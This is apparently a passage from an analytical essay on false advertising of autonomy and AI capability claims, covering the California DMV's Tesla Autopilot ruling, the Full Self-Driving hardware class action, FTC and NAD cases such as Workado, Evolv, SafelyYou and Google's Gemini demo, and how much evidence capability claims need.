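Tesla has used the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016. Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* notes that both names referred to Level 2 systems, so the driver had to pay constant attention. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state and can suspend those licenses over misleading advertising. It began investigating Tesla in May 2021 and filed a complaint in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), but the DMV dates its accusations to November 2023.

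The California DMV challenged the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and the statement that the system was designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Most of this wording appeared on Tesla's website. According to the agency's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements ran, and still could not in December 2025.

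The sentence about trips shows how the four questions work. The task it describes is a whole journey, and it mentions no conditions, so reasonable buyers would expect the car to handle ordinary journeys. According to the sentence, the person in the driver's seat has nothing to do. It doesn't mention mistakes, but few people would guess that someone with "no action required" is legally the driver and responsible for a crash. Tesla could point to the words "designed to be able to", which describe an aim more than a result. But buyers have little reason to read them that way, because companies routinely say that a product is designed to do what it already does.

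Administrative Law Judge Juliet Cox heard the case from 21 to 25 July 2025 and issued a proposed decision on 20 November. Electrek quotes Cox as calling the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual" because the car did not fully drive itself. But Cox wrote that Tesla, in using the name "Autopilot", was following "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

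The name Autopilot is ambiguous. A consumer who knows that a trained pilot supervises an aircraft's autopilot could correctly conclude that the car needs supervision too, but one who knows only that an autopilot flies the plane would conclude that the car drives itself. Under the FTC's approach, the seller is responsible for the false meaning even though the other is true, and Cox's finding that the ambiguity was intentional would count heavily against Tesla.

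Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

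In January 2026 Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February the DMV announced that the company had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would keep its licenses (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already sued to overturn the ruling, in a complaint dated 13 February. It wants the court to declare that the ruling violates the First Amendment and to find that Tesla did not receive a fair hearing, according to GearCrushers' *Tesla appeals California Autopilot ruling on First Amendment grounds*. The suit appears still pending.

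### Tesla's defenses

Tesla's main defense is that it warned drivers. Its marketing and manuals repeatedly state that the systems are not autonomous and need constant supervision, and Tesla argues that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing these warnings. If so, this is better disclosure than Microsoft's unlinked support pages on Copilot's file limits. But "Full Self-Driving" and "requires active supervision" cannot both be literally true, so a buyer who reads both has to guess which one to discount. A qualifying disclosure can narrow a claim, as "select" does in Samsung's "select fresh foods", but it cannot easily reverse one. The warnings probably do more to keep drivers safe than to inform their purchase, because drivers get them again whenever the car prompts them to pay attention.

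Tesla also argued that "capability" referred to the future. At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers said the phrase meant that the cars would be able to drive themselves after software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Cox refused to dismiss the case on that ground before the DMV had presented its evidence. "Capability" can refer to the future, as when a seller says that a television is capable of receiving channels not yet on air. But the sentence about trips weakens Tesla's argument because it describes the system in the present tense. A promise of future autonomy is also still a factual claim if it implies that the car already has everything except the software, which is the issue in the federal class action described below.

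Tesla complains that the DMV presented no evidence of actual confusion, and GearCrushers notes that no consumers testified. Under deception law, an advertisement generally only has to be likely to mislead, so the DMV did not need a confused customer. Still, the objection is stronger for "Autopilot" than for "Full Self-Driving". A judge can decide without a survey that "full" does not mean "partial", but "Autopilot" is ambiguous. Its meaning depends on what ordinary people think an autopilot does, and a judge's impression of that is weaker evidence than a survey.

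Tesla commissioned a survey, and Electrek reports that the company's polling expert found the names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. That is well above the 20 percent or so that courts usually look for. However, Electrek does not mention a control group whose confusion rate could be subtracted from that figure, and "partly confused" might include people who were merely unsure about a detail. The poll still hurts Tesla, because a company has no reason to design a survey that exaggerates the problem.

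Tesla's recent subscription growth is little help in judging whether the name "Full Self-Driving" attracted buyers before the company added "(Supervised)" to it. Tesla told investors early in 2026 that it had 1.1 million Full Self-Driving subscribers, and *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) reports 1.48 million active subscriptions for the second quarter. Both figures date from after the name change, and in February Tesla also ended the $8,000 one-time purchase, leaving only the $99 monthly subscription.

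Tesla raised a free-speech defense in 2023, arguing that California's rules restricted truthful statements. The Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so this defense depends mostly on whether the names misled people. Tesla's strongest free-speech argument is about the remedy. The Court said in *In re R.M.J.* (1982) that a state may not completely ban potentially misleading information that a seller could present without deceiving anyone. The DMV accepted "Full Self-Driving" with "(Supervised)" added, but says it required Tesla to stop using "Autopilot." Tesla could reasonably ask why a similar addition would not have fixed "Autopilot," the more ambiguous name.

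Two further arguments seem weaker. Tesla said it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval", since the agency had known about both names for years and done nothing. The agency's silence may show that its staff did not find the names obviously misleading, but buyers never agreed to that inaction, and courts rarely stop a regulator from acting because it delayed. Tesla also claimed a Seventh Amendment right to a jury, as the Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025) reports, but the Supreme Court has long held that this amendment does not bind the states.

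### What people infer from a name

Researchers had tested such names years before the ruling. For *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed about 2,000 drivers on the names of five Level 2 systems then on sale: Autopilot, Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist. Each driver saw two of the names at random, without the car brand or any description, and said which activities would be safe while using each system.

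Forty-eight percent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with no more than 33 percent for any other name. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the other names. More people thought hands-free driving was safe with Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel, than with Super Cruise, which General Motors had designed for hands-free driving on mapped highways.

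The result supports Cox's view that many people misread "Autopilot". It does not measure exactly how many the name misled, because the other four names are not a neutral control. "Super Cruise" may also suggest that the car drives alone, in which case the 15-point difference understates the effect. The survey could also overstate how many Tesla customers were misled, because they saw the company's warnings and Teoh's respondents saw only the name. The survey did not include "Full Self-Driving".

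The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety came closer to testing a whole advertisement in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020). Its researchers introduced 90 people to the same Level 2 system. Some were told it was called AutonoDrive and heard mainly about its capabilities and convenience, while the others were told it was called DriveAssist and heard mainly about its limits and the driver's duties. Forty-two percent of the AutonoDrive group said the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, compared with 11 percent of the DriveAssist group.

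If the groups were equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval for that 31-point difference runs from about 14 to 48 points, so the effect is very probably real but its size is uncertain. The researchers changed the name and the briefing together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. This matters less for judging a net impression than it would in a psychology experiment, because buyers also encounter a name together with its sales talk. But it matters a great deal for Tesla's defense that an ambitious name and a cautious briefing together leave buyers correctly informed. To test that defense, researchers would need to add a group who heard about AutonoDrive's limits.

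Experience with a system does not reliably correct a driver's first impression of it. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems, 53 percent of Super Cruise users, 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. These differences may have little to do with the systems' names, because the drivers had chosen their cars and the systems worked differently. Super Cruise's figure may be the highest because drivers who can take their hands off the wheel for an hour start to feel that they don't need to do anything.

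This earlier work is about cars and applies only partly to software. Buyers might expect an "agent" to act unwatched, as an estate agent or travel agent does, or they might know the word only as the industry's label for a kind of program. "Copilot" suggests that someone else is in charge, so it is a more modest name than "Autopilot". A company could test how buyers understand "agent" by giving two groups the same product description, calling the product an agent for one group and an assistant for the other, and asking which tasks people would let it finish without checking. Because only the name would change, the experiment would avoid the AAA study's main weakness.

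### The class action over the "hardware" statement

The federal case concerns a more technical autonomy claim. In October 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that every new Tesla had the hardware for Level 5 driving. Tesla then stated on its website that all its cars had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability". Thomas LoSavio, a California buyer, paid $8,000 for two software packages in early 2017 and later sued.

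The statement does not describe what the car does today, but a buyer would still conclude from it that the car needed only software and official permission to become fully autonomous. In the *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the evidence against that conclusion. An expert for the buyers said that the sensors in every version of the hardware performed poorly in bad weather. Tesla had not demonstrated a long autonomous drive, and there was evidence that it had never applied to California for approval of a Level 3 or higher car. In 2024 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to upgrade an older computer in cars whose owners had bought Full Self-Driving.

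Tesla again relied on its disclosures, including a notice that self-driving depended on "validation and regulatory approval". Lin answered that a buyer could believe both the notice and the hardware claim. The notice might have strengthened the claim by leading buyers to blame regulators for a delay that had technical causes. Lin found the manuals' warnings irrelevant because they described what the car could currently do, not what its hardware would eventually allow.

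The website also had a video in which a Tesla drove itself and a voice said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Lin had earlier dismissed the claim based on this video because the car was driving itself, though allegedly badly, and the video gave no date for full autonomy. That reading is narrow, because many viewers would probably conclude that the car they could buy needed a driver only because the law required one, which a single filmed drive cannot show.

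The harder issue was whether thousands of buyers could sue together. A class action requires common proof, so Lin had to decide whether nearly all class members had seen the hardware statement. In August 2025 Lin concluded that they had, at least while it was on the website. Tesla does no traditional advertising and has no independent dealers, and its Autopilot page was typically the only detailed written description of the package. Lin reasoned that someone about to spend thousands of dollars on software would almost certainly read it. The classes excluded people who had bought only the cheaper Enhanced Autopilot package, because it came with no promise of full self-driving. Most later buyers could not join because they had accepted an arbitration clause.

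Tesla responded that of the more than 11 million people who visited its site in December 2019, only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page. Lin rightly replied that most visitors to a car company's website are not buying a driving package, so 11 million is the wrong denominator. The useful figure would be the share of package buyers who had opened the page before paying, and neither side seems to have produced it.

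On 16 October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed Lin's order. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges held that the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. Ehsan adds that a customer could buy without visiting the Autopilot page, so the buyers could not show that all of them had read the statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was true. Its ruling is unpublished and does not bind judges in other cases. The suit continues before Lin.

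The buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for such classes, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The court does not appear to have answered yet. If the result stands, few owners will sue alone, because a lawyer would cost more than the package did. Ehsan expects class actions to struggle when the claims appeared on pages buyers had to seek out, and to do better when every buyer saw them. On that reasoning, an autonomy claim in a product's name or on its checkout page carries more legal risk than the same claim in a blog post.

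Tesla's investors had even less success with their claim that the company and Musk had misrepresented the safety, capability and development of its self-driving technology from 2019 to 2023. The Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal of their suit in December, two weeks before the DMV announced its decision. Securities fraud requires a knowing or reckless falsehood, and the court looked for statements that contradicted what Tesla knew when it made them. An executive who sincerely predicts a self-driving car next year may therefore escape liability to shareholders, even though the same prediction on a product page can deceive car buyers.

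### Software that replaces a worker

The FTC's cases on autonomous software have involved much simpler failures. Growth Cave sold people a business in online courses and said its software, GrowthBox, would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running the business. According to the FTC, users still had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and write the messages the software sent to potential customers. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) describes the settlement, which the agency announced on 27 January 2026.

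The claim fails on the third question, because so much of the work remained with the buyer. But the percentage would be hard to judge even for a better product, because it is unclear what it is a percentage of. Suppose running a course involves ten jobs that together take 20 hours a week, and software does seven of them, which take 3 hours. It has automated 70 percent of the jobs but only 15 percent of the hours. If it also sends a thousand copies of a message the user wrote, it has performed nearly 100 percent of the actions, but someone buying a business to run in their spare time will care about the hours.

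The proposed orders bar Growth Cave's operators from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to increase revenue or otherwise improve "profitability, effectiveness, or efficiency". DLA Piper reads this as covering both false claims that a product uses AI and misleading claims about what the AI achieves. The FTC had used nearly identical wording in its 2025 orders against Ascend Ecom, Empire Holdings Group and FBA Machine. The wording does not mention autonomy, but a false promise that software will do a person's work is presumably a misrepresentation about efficiency.

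Air AI went further, claiming that its software could replace human customer-service staff. The company's $18 million settlement also covers earnings promises and refund guarantees, so it doesn't establish how well software must perform before its maker may call it a replacement for staff.

"Replace" implies a comparison with the people who do the job now. The advertiser would need to give the software and those workers the same kinds of calls, including angry callers and unusual requests, and count how many each resolves without help. Software that handles 90 percent of calls and passes the rest to a person could let a firm with ten employees manage with fewer, but a firm with one employee would still need somebody to take calls. The business also still bears the risk of errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer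 about bereavement fares, although the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other programs, have since become much better. In late 2026 the best of them complete long tasks unaided, particularly in programming, where they often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. A company that advertises such an agent as working on its own may be telling the truth about many tasks. The dispute is then about which tasks it reliably completes unaided, and most of the evidence that decided the cases above becomes less useful. Neither an investigator's failure to find hidden manual work nor a company's film of a genuine unaided success shows that the claim is true.

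An advertisement might say that an agent "runs your online shop while you sleep". The agent might answer customers, reorder stock and adjust prices well, but approve refunds for people who never returned the goods. Refunds are a routine part of running a shop, so the owner would soon notice this problem, and under the rule on unqualified words the advertisement should mention it. Failing to handle customs forms for a country the shop rarely ships to would matter much less. For each task the phrase covers, the company needs to know how often the agent finishes correctly without human intervention. That share can fall quickly as a task gets longer, because each step adds another chance of error.

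An autonomy claim can be true even if a person has to do something. If a travel agent program finds flights, compares them and requires one click before it pays, most buyers would still agree that it books their trips, and many would want the click. They would not agree if they had to correct the dates on every third booking. Companies can make this difference clear in a few words. A Tesla buyer can learn from "(Supervised)" that someone must watch, but not how closely. "Books your trip and asks before it pays" is more informative because it states which task the program does and when a person has to act.

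## Checking the evidence behind a capability claim

After working out what an advertisement told buyers, a regulator or critic asks whether the advertiser had enough evidence for that message when the advertisement ran.

### Evidence before the claim

The FTC established advertisers' duty to have evidence for their claims in its 1972 *Pfizer* decision. Pfizer had advertised that its product Un-Burn eliminated the pain of sunburned skin, and the FTC argued that the company had no scientific basis for saying so, according to Quimbee's *In re Pfizer, Inc*. The agency warned that a claim without a reasonable basis is illegal "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true", according to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law-review note on the decision.

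In its 1984 statement on substantiation, the FTC explained why even a true claim can be deceptive. A seller who makes an objective claim also implies having good reason to believe it, and buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller was guessing. If the seller was guessing, that implication is false even when the product works. According to BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*, the FTC also used the statement to make explicit that sellers must have good reason before they make the claim, which it had not done in *Pfizer*.

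The duty to have evidence covers implied claims too. The FTC accepted that a firm is unlikely to have evidence for a claim it doesn't think it made, but it expects firms to recognize the reasonable readings of their own advertisements. A company that shows its assistant checking a lease therefore needs evidence that the assistant checks leases accurately, even if the script never mentions accuracy.

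Evidence gathered after an advertisement runs has limited uses. If it proves the claim true, the FTC will often decide not to bring a case, so in practice a company that guessed correctly runs a fairly small risk of prosecution. Later evidence may also show that an apparent flaw in the original tests made no practical difference, or persuade the agency to write a narrower order. But a company cannot make up for inadequate original evidence with entirely new tests. Later proof may also be hard to produce for an AI product if the company has since replaced the model it advertised.

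### How much evidence is enough

If an advertisement doesn't indicate how well supported its claim is, the FTC assumes that buyers expect the claim to have a reasonable basis, and it weighs six factors to decide what counts as one. The factors are easiest to understand by comparing two imaginary products, a recipe helper that "suggests dinners from whatever is in your fridge" and a camera for older people's homes that "detects 99 percent of falls".

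| Factor | Recipe helper | Fall detector |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | A general claim that users can check by cooking | A precise figure that a family cannot check |
| Product | A cheap app for everyday use | A safety device for frail people |
| Consequences of a false claim | A bad dinner and some wasted food | An injured person waits on the floor while relatives assume the camera is watching |
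| Benefits of a truthful claim | Convenience and less waste | Faster help after a fall |
| Cost of developing evidence | Low, because developers can run hundreds of requests in a day | Higher, because real falls are rare and staged ones may look different |
| What experts in the field consider reasonable | Probably a trial judged by competent cooks | Probably a controlled test on many realistic falls |

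The FTC did not say how much weight each factor has, and the factors can conflict. Expensive testing and a large benefit from a true claim are reasons to accept less evidence, because a very strict standard could keep useful information from buyers. For the fall detector, however, the harm from a false claim would probably outweigh both.

The maker of the recipe helper could give it 300 typical lists of ingredients and ask cooks whether the suggested dinners use those ingredients and would be edible. If the camera catches all 299 falls in a test, its maker can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 99 percent of falls like those tested, because a camera that missed 1 fall in 100 would have only about a 5 percent chance of catching 299 in a row (0.99 to the power of 299). If the camera misses one, the company needs about 470 falls in total to be equally confident. A test of 20 falls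 is far too small, because even a camera that misses one fall in eight would catch all 20 about 7 percent of the time. The test falls also need to resemble real ones, since healthy volunteers dropping onto a mattress may look quite different from an 85-year-old sliding out of bed in the dark.

Different claims about the same product can need different evidence. If the recipe helper's maker advertises its dinners as safe for people with nut allergies, a panel of cooks is no longer enough, because one wrong answer could kill someone.

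The cost factor will often count against companies that sell AI software, because they can run a thousand test requests overnight, while a drug company may need years to test a pill. Paying qualified people to judge the answers is usually the expensive part, but it costs little compared with a national advertising campaign.

For health and safety claims, the FTC generally asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". It is less clear when claims about AI products need scientific evidence. The FTC's order against Workado, the seller of the AI-text detector, required "competent and reliable evidence", and its order against IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software, required "competent and reliable testing". Even the order against Evolv, whose scanners look for weapons in schools, leaves out the word "scientific". But the definition in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed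 Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) still requires qualified people to conduct Evolv's tests objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. A company would therefore gain little by arguing that its evidence need not be scientific.

### Claims that state their own level of proof

Some advertisers tell buyers how strong their evidence is, with phrases such as "tests prove" or "studies show". Lawyers call these establishment claims. The FTC expects the advertiser to have at least the level of support it advertised, so "clinical trials prove" requires clinical trials even for a product that would otherwise need much less evidence. A precise number can have the same effect, because a buyer who reads that a product is 98.3 percent accurate will reasonably assume that someone measured it.

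Kelley Drye's *Is It Time to Rethink Establishment Claims?* treats an advertisement that cites testing as making two claims, one about the product and one about the testing. The article discusses *Kwan v. SanMedica*, a 2017 case about a supplement advertised as "clinically tested" to raise human growth hormone by 682 percent. If no such test took place, the statement about testing is false, whether or not the supplement works. But the maker could then delete "clinically tested" and keep the rest, and buyers could recover only what those two words had added to the price. This argument works reasonably well for private lawsuits, but it would not help the company with the FTC, which also requires a reasonable basis for the remaining claim.

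The test must also have measured what the advertisement claims. Microsoft surveyed Copilot users, but it asked how productive they felt, not how much they produced.

### Who has to prove what

The FTC can win a case by showing that the advertiser lacked adequate evidence for its claim, without determining whether the product works, but private plaintiffs in California have to prove that the claim is false or misleading.

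The leading case concerned King Bio, which sold homeopathic remedies for problems ranging from snoring to tobacco cravings. A private group, the National Council Against Health Fraud, sued over the advertising for 50 of the remedies. Its expert testified that homeopathy in general does not work, but the group had not tested any of the 50 products. It argued that King Bio should have to prove the products worked.

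The California Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2003). A California statute lets the attorney general and certain other officials, but not private plaintiffs, demand an advertiser's evidence. The court thought the legislature had good reason for this limit, because letting anyone demand evidence could expose advertisers to harassment and reveal their trade secrets. Even those officials must still prove in court that the advertising was false or misleading, so their position is weaker than the FTC's. The Ninth Circuit followed *King Bio* in *Kwan*, according to FindLaw, and federal judges in California were still citing the rule in 2025, according to Syfert's *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc*.

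Plaintiffs do not always need to test the product themselves. Tushnet (2017) describes *Rosendez v. Green Pharmaceuticals*, a suit over a homeopathic snoring remedy. The trial court ruled against the buyers partly because they had no test results, and an appeals court reversed. The following year the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over ginkgo pills to continue because the buyer's expert and other evidence, if believed, showed that the pills did not sharpen the mind. According to Severson & Werson, the buyer only had to persuade a judge or jury that the claim was more likely false than true. These rulings are hard to fully reconcile with *King Bio*, where expert testimony about homeopathy in general was not enough. Plaintiffs are probably safest bringing evidence about the specific product or its ingredients.

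Frankfurt Kurnit's *Challenging False Advertising* explains that NAD generally puts the burden on the advertiser to support its claims. A competitor who suspects that a claim has no support but cannot prove it false therefore has a good reason to go to NAD instead of a court.

Suppose a company advertises that its assistant "catches 95 percent of billing errors" but has never tested it. The FTC can ask for the company's evidence and bring a case because there is none. A California buyer has to test the claim, by collecting bills with known errors and running them through the assistant. This is much easier than testing a homeopathic remedy, since a few hundred bills would be enough and the results would be ready the same day.

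Buyers may struggle to prove their case because the company may have replaced the model since the sale, and only the company can run the old one, if it still has a copy. In *King Bio*, the court noted that judges occasionally shift the burden of proof to a defendant whose wrongdoing, such as destroying evidence, has made proof practically impossible. Buyers could argue that withdrawing the model was this kind of wrongdoing. But companies replace models in the normal course of business, so the argument would probably fail unless the company deleted the old model after learning of the dispute. Buyers would also need some evidence of their own before the burden could shift.

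The California rule also discourages companies from testing their products. If a company tests its assistant and finds 70 percent accuracy, buyers can use that result to prove the advertisement false. The FTC's rule counteracts this by making it a violation to advertise a capability without testing it, but the agency has the staff to bring only a few cases.

### Workado and the wrong kind of text

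Many companies in AI cases had evidence for a different claim from the one they advertised. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado said its detector could tell with 98.3 percent accuracy whether a person or a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Bard had written a text. It also said it had trained the detector on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

Workado had not trained its detector. It used a free model that two Norwegian students had built for an undergraduate thesis on academic writing. The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Sivesind and Winje report in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that it classified 98.2 percent of abstracts correctly and caught 99.7 percent of those written by ChatGPT. Workado did no testing of its own and relied on the students' results.

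The students also published results for other kinds of text, on which the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5 percent and it caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. The training material probably explains most of the drop. Research abstracts are similar in length, tone and structure, so a model can learn to identify the AI-written ones by small habits ChatGPT shows in that format. Those habits may be missing from a product description, and Claude or Bard may have different ones. Broader training doesn't fully solve the problem. A related model, which the students trained on both Wikipedia introductions and abstracts, scored 99.7 percent on Wikipedia text but only 82.9 percent on abstracts, using a measure that combines missed AI texts and human texts wrongly flagged as AI.

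When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it put the detector's accuracy on general-purpose text at 53 percent and said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison slightly understates the detector's performance. If the 74.5 and 53.2 percent figures came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector must have recognized about 96 percent of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), while a coin toss would mislabel half of them as AI.

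For many of Workado's customers, though, the relevant figure is 53 percent. The company sold the detector largely to marketers, who used it to check whether their own AI-written text would be detected. The detector's success with human writing doesn't help someone who submits only AI-written text. A teacher whose students mostly write their own essays would see an accuracy well above 74.5 percent, but would still miss almost half of the essays that AI wrote. Accuracy therefore depends on how much of the submitted text is AI-written, and none of the figures for ordinary text comes near 98.3 percent. The FTC did not need to choose among them, because it alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported.

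### Evolv and IntelliVision

According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. Evolv might have been able to support a claim about finding weapons at one sensitivity setting and one about fast entry at another. But a school can use only one setting at a time, so an advertiser that promises both needs to test both at the same setting.

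Evolv also advertised a report by a "fully independent" sports-security center. According to the *Concurring Statement* on Evolv (2024) by Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, the FTC alleged that the company had helped design the test and remove negative findings from the report. Readers would have trusted the report less had they known this, even if every remaining number was correct. Evolv settled without admitting the allegations.

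IntelliVision said its facial-recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and that it had trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, found that the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but its algorithms did not rank in the laboratory's top 100 on one common measure of error.

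The word "bias" was harder to judge, because people disagree about what it means. Some would call software unbiased only if its error rates are equal across groups, while others would ask whether the developers had tried to avoid unfair differences. In his *Concurring Statement* on IntelliVision (2024), Ferguson declined to choose a definition. He reasoned that the company could have specified what it meant and, since it had not, had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. Makers of AI assistants who advertise them as "safe", "private" or "unbiased" would face the same burden. They could reduce it by making a more specific claim, such as that they do not use customers' conversations for training.

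### SafelyYou and the word "proven"

SafelyYou, which sells cameras and software that detect falls in assisted-living and memory-care homes, had far more evidence than Workado. According to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, the company gave NAD an analysis of more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities over five years, along with peer-reviewed publications, case studies and satisfaction surveys. NAD opened the inquiry itself and closed it on 3 August 2026.

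NAD accepted that residents fell less often in homes that used SafelyYou's system, but found that the evidence did not support the broad claim "Proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care". SafelyYou stated in its own report that "no causal attribution" was possible. Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* explains that caregivers had used the system's information to change residents' care, and that the studies did not separate the AI's effect from the caregivers'.

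That last objection is less convincing than it sounds, because a home's managers want to know whether residents will fall less often once caregivers have the system. They don't need to know how much of the improvement came from the software alone. The more serious possibility is that falls would have declined anyway. Suppose a home averages 10 falls a month and buys the system after a month with 15. If the next month is average, falls drop by a third even if the system does nothing. A home may also hire more staff or repair its floors at the same time. Counting 143,000 falls instead of 1,000 solves neither problem. SafelyYou could instead install the system in randomly chosen homes first and compare them with homes still waiting for it.

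BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026) lists several narrower claims that NAD accepted. They include claims that the system alerts staff "within seconds" and that it is "proven to reduce falls by 40%" and related emergency-room visits by 80 percent "in the senior living communities we serve".

NAD's reason for allowing "proven" in that claim but not in the broader one is hard to see. Kilpatrick attributes the difference to SafelyYou limiting the narrower claim to communities that use the product. This limit stops readers from assuming that every home will see the same reduction, but it does not show that the system caused the reduction in those communities. NAD may have thought readers would take the specific percentages as a report of what happened there. "Falls dropped by 40 percent in communities that use our system"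 would express that meaning while suggesting less strongly that the system caused the drop.

SafelyYou also claimed that its system detects falls "with over 99% accuracy". NAD found the claim supported, but recommended that the company disclose its basis, including that it rested on a single study. Buyers can then judge whether the study's setting and residents resemble their own. SafelyYou agreed to follow all the recommendations. It could still face FTC action over the claim, because the FTC said in 1984 that approval by a self-regulatory body would not automatically shield a company.

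"Accuracy" can be a misleading measure for a product that looks for rare events. Suppose a camera judges 500 movements a day, such as sitting down or picking up a book, and the resident falls once a month. If it mistakes 1 percent of ordinary movements for falls, it produces about five false alarms a day, or 150 for every real fall. A broken camera that never raised an alarm would be right about 14,999 of the month's 15,000 movements, or more than 99.99 percent. *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) reports that Kami Vision, which sold a fall detector for private homes, advertised "99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts". Even if the accuracy figure were true, it would not support the promise of no false alerts. NAD never analyzed the claim, because the company had stopped selling the product and dropped its claims. SafelyYou's claim of "only one false alarm per sensor every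 two years", which NAD also found supported, is much more informative for a buyer.

### Demonstrations as evidence

Companies often present a filmed demonstration as proof, since viewers can apparently see for themselves that the product works. The main American case on such films concerns television commercials in which Colgate-Palmolive appeared to spread Rapid Shave shaving cream on sandpaper and immediately shave it clean. The material on screen was actually plexiglass covered in sand, and real sandpaper of that kind had to soak for about 80 minutes before it could be shaved.

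At the Supreme Court, Colgate no longer disputed that it had misrepresented the soaking time. It argued only that using plexiglass in place of sandpaper did not matter, because buyers care whether the cream works, not how a commercial is made. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, Warren (1965) disagreed. Colgate had told viewers that the cream could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had confirmed this, and that they were watching the experiment. The last claim was false and material, so the commercials would have been deceptive even if the cream had worked as shown. Warren compared the film to a false testimonial, because both lead buyers to believe they can rely on something besides the seller's word.

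The ruling allows some props. An advertiser can photograph mashed potato in place of ice cream, which melts under studio lights, as long as it doesn't use the potato to prove something about the ice cream.

On 6 December 2023, Google released a video for its Gemini model that raised similar questions. Kelley Drye describes how Gemini appeared to identify drawings, interpret gestures and follow a sleight-of-hand trick while a person talked to it. The video opened with the notice "Sequences shortened throughout". Viewers had to click "more" below the video to see Google's statement that it had reduced the delay before answers and shortened the answers. Google also linked to a blog post about how it had made the video. It acknowledged at the time that it had prompted the model with still images from the footage and with typed text.

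The National Advertising Division (NAD) asked whether Google's demonstration video accurately showed how Gemini responded to spoken and video prompts, and how quickly. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), Google agreed to unlist the video, which removed it from search results, and to show it only with an explanatory blog post. NAD did not decide whether the video was misleading.

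Under *Colgate-Palmolive*, Google's weakest point would have been the kind of input rather than the editing. The opening notice disclosed that the video was faster than reality, though not by how much. It did not disclose that the spoken conversation was a reconstruction. Google could answer that the model had produced the responses, but the Supreme Court rejected much the same argument from Colgate about shaving cream. A viewer who wanted an assistant that could watch and listen would have cared whether the conversation had taken place as shown.

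### Choosing the best take

An advertiser can also mislead viewers with an unedited film that uses no props. An AI product may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the company can repeat a task until it works and show only that take. If a feature succeeds 40 percent of the time, the chance that six independent attempts all fail is 0.6 to the sixth power, or about 5 percent, which gives the company about a 95 percent chance of at least one clean take. A feature that works only one time in ten needs 29 attempts for the same chance.

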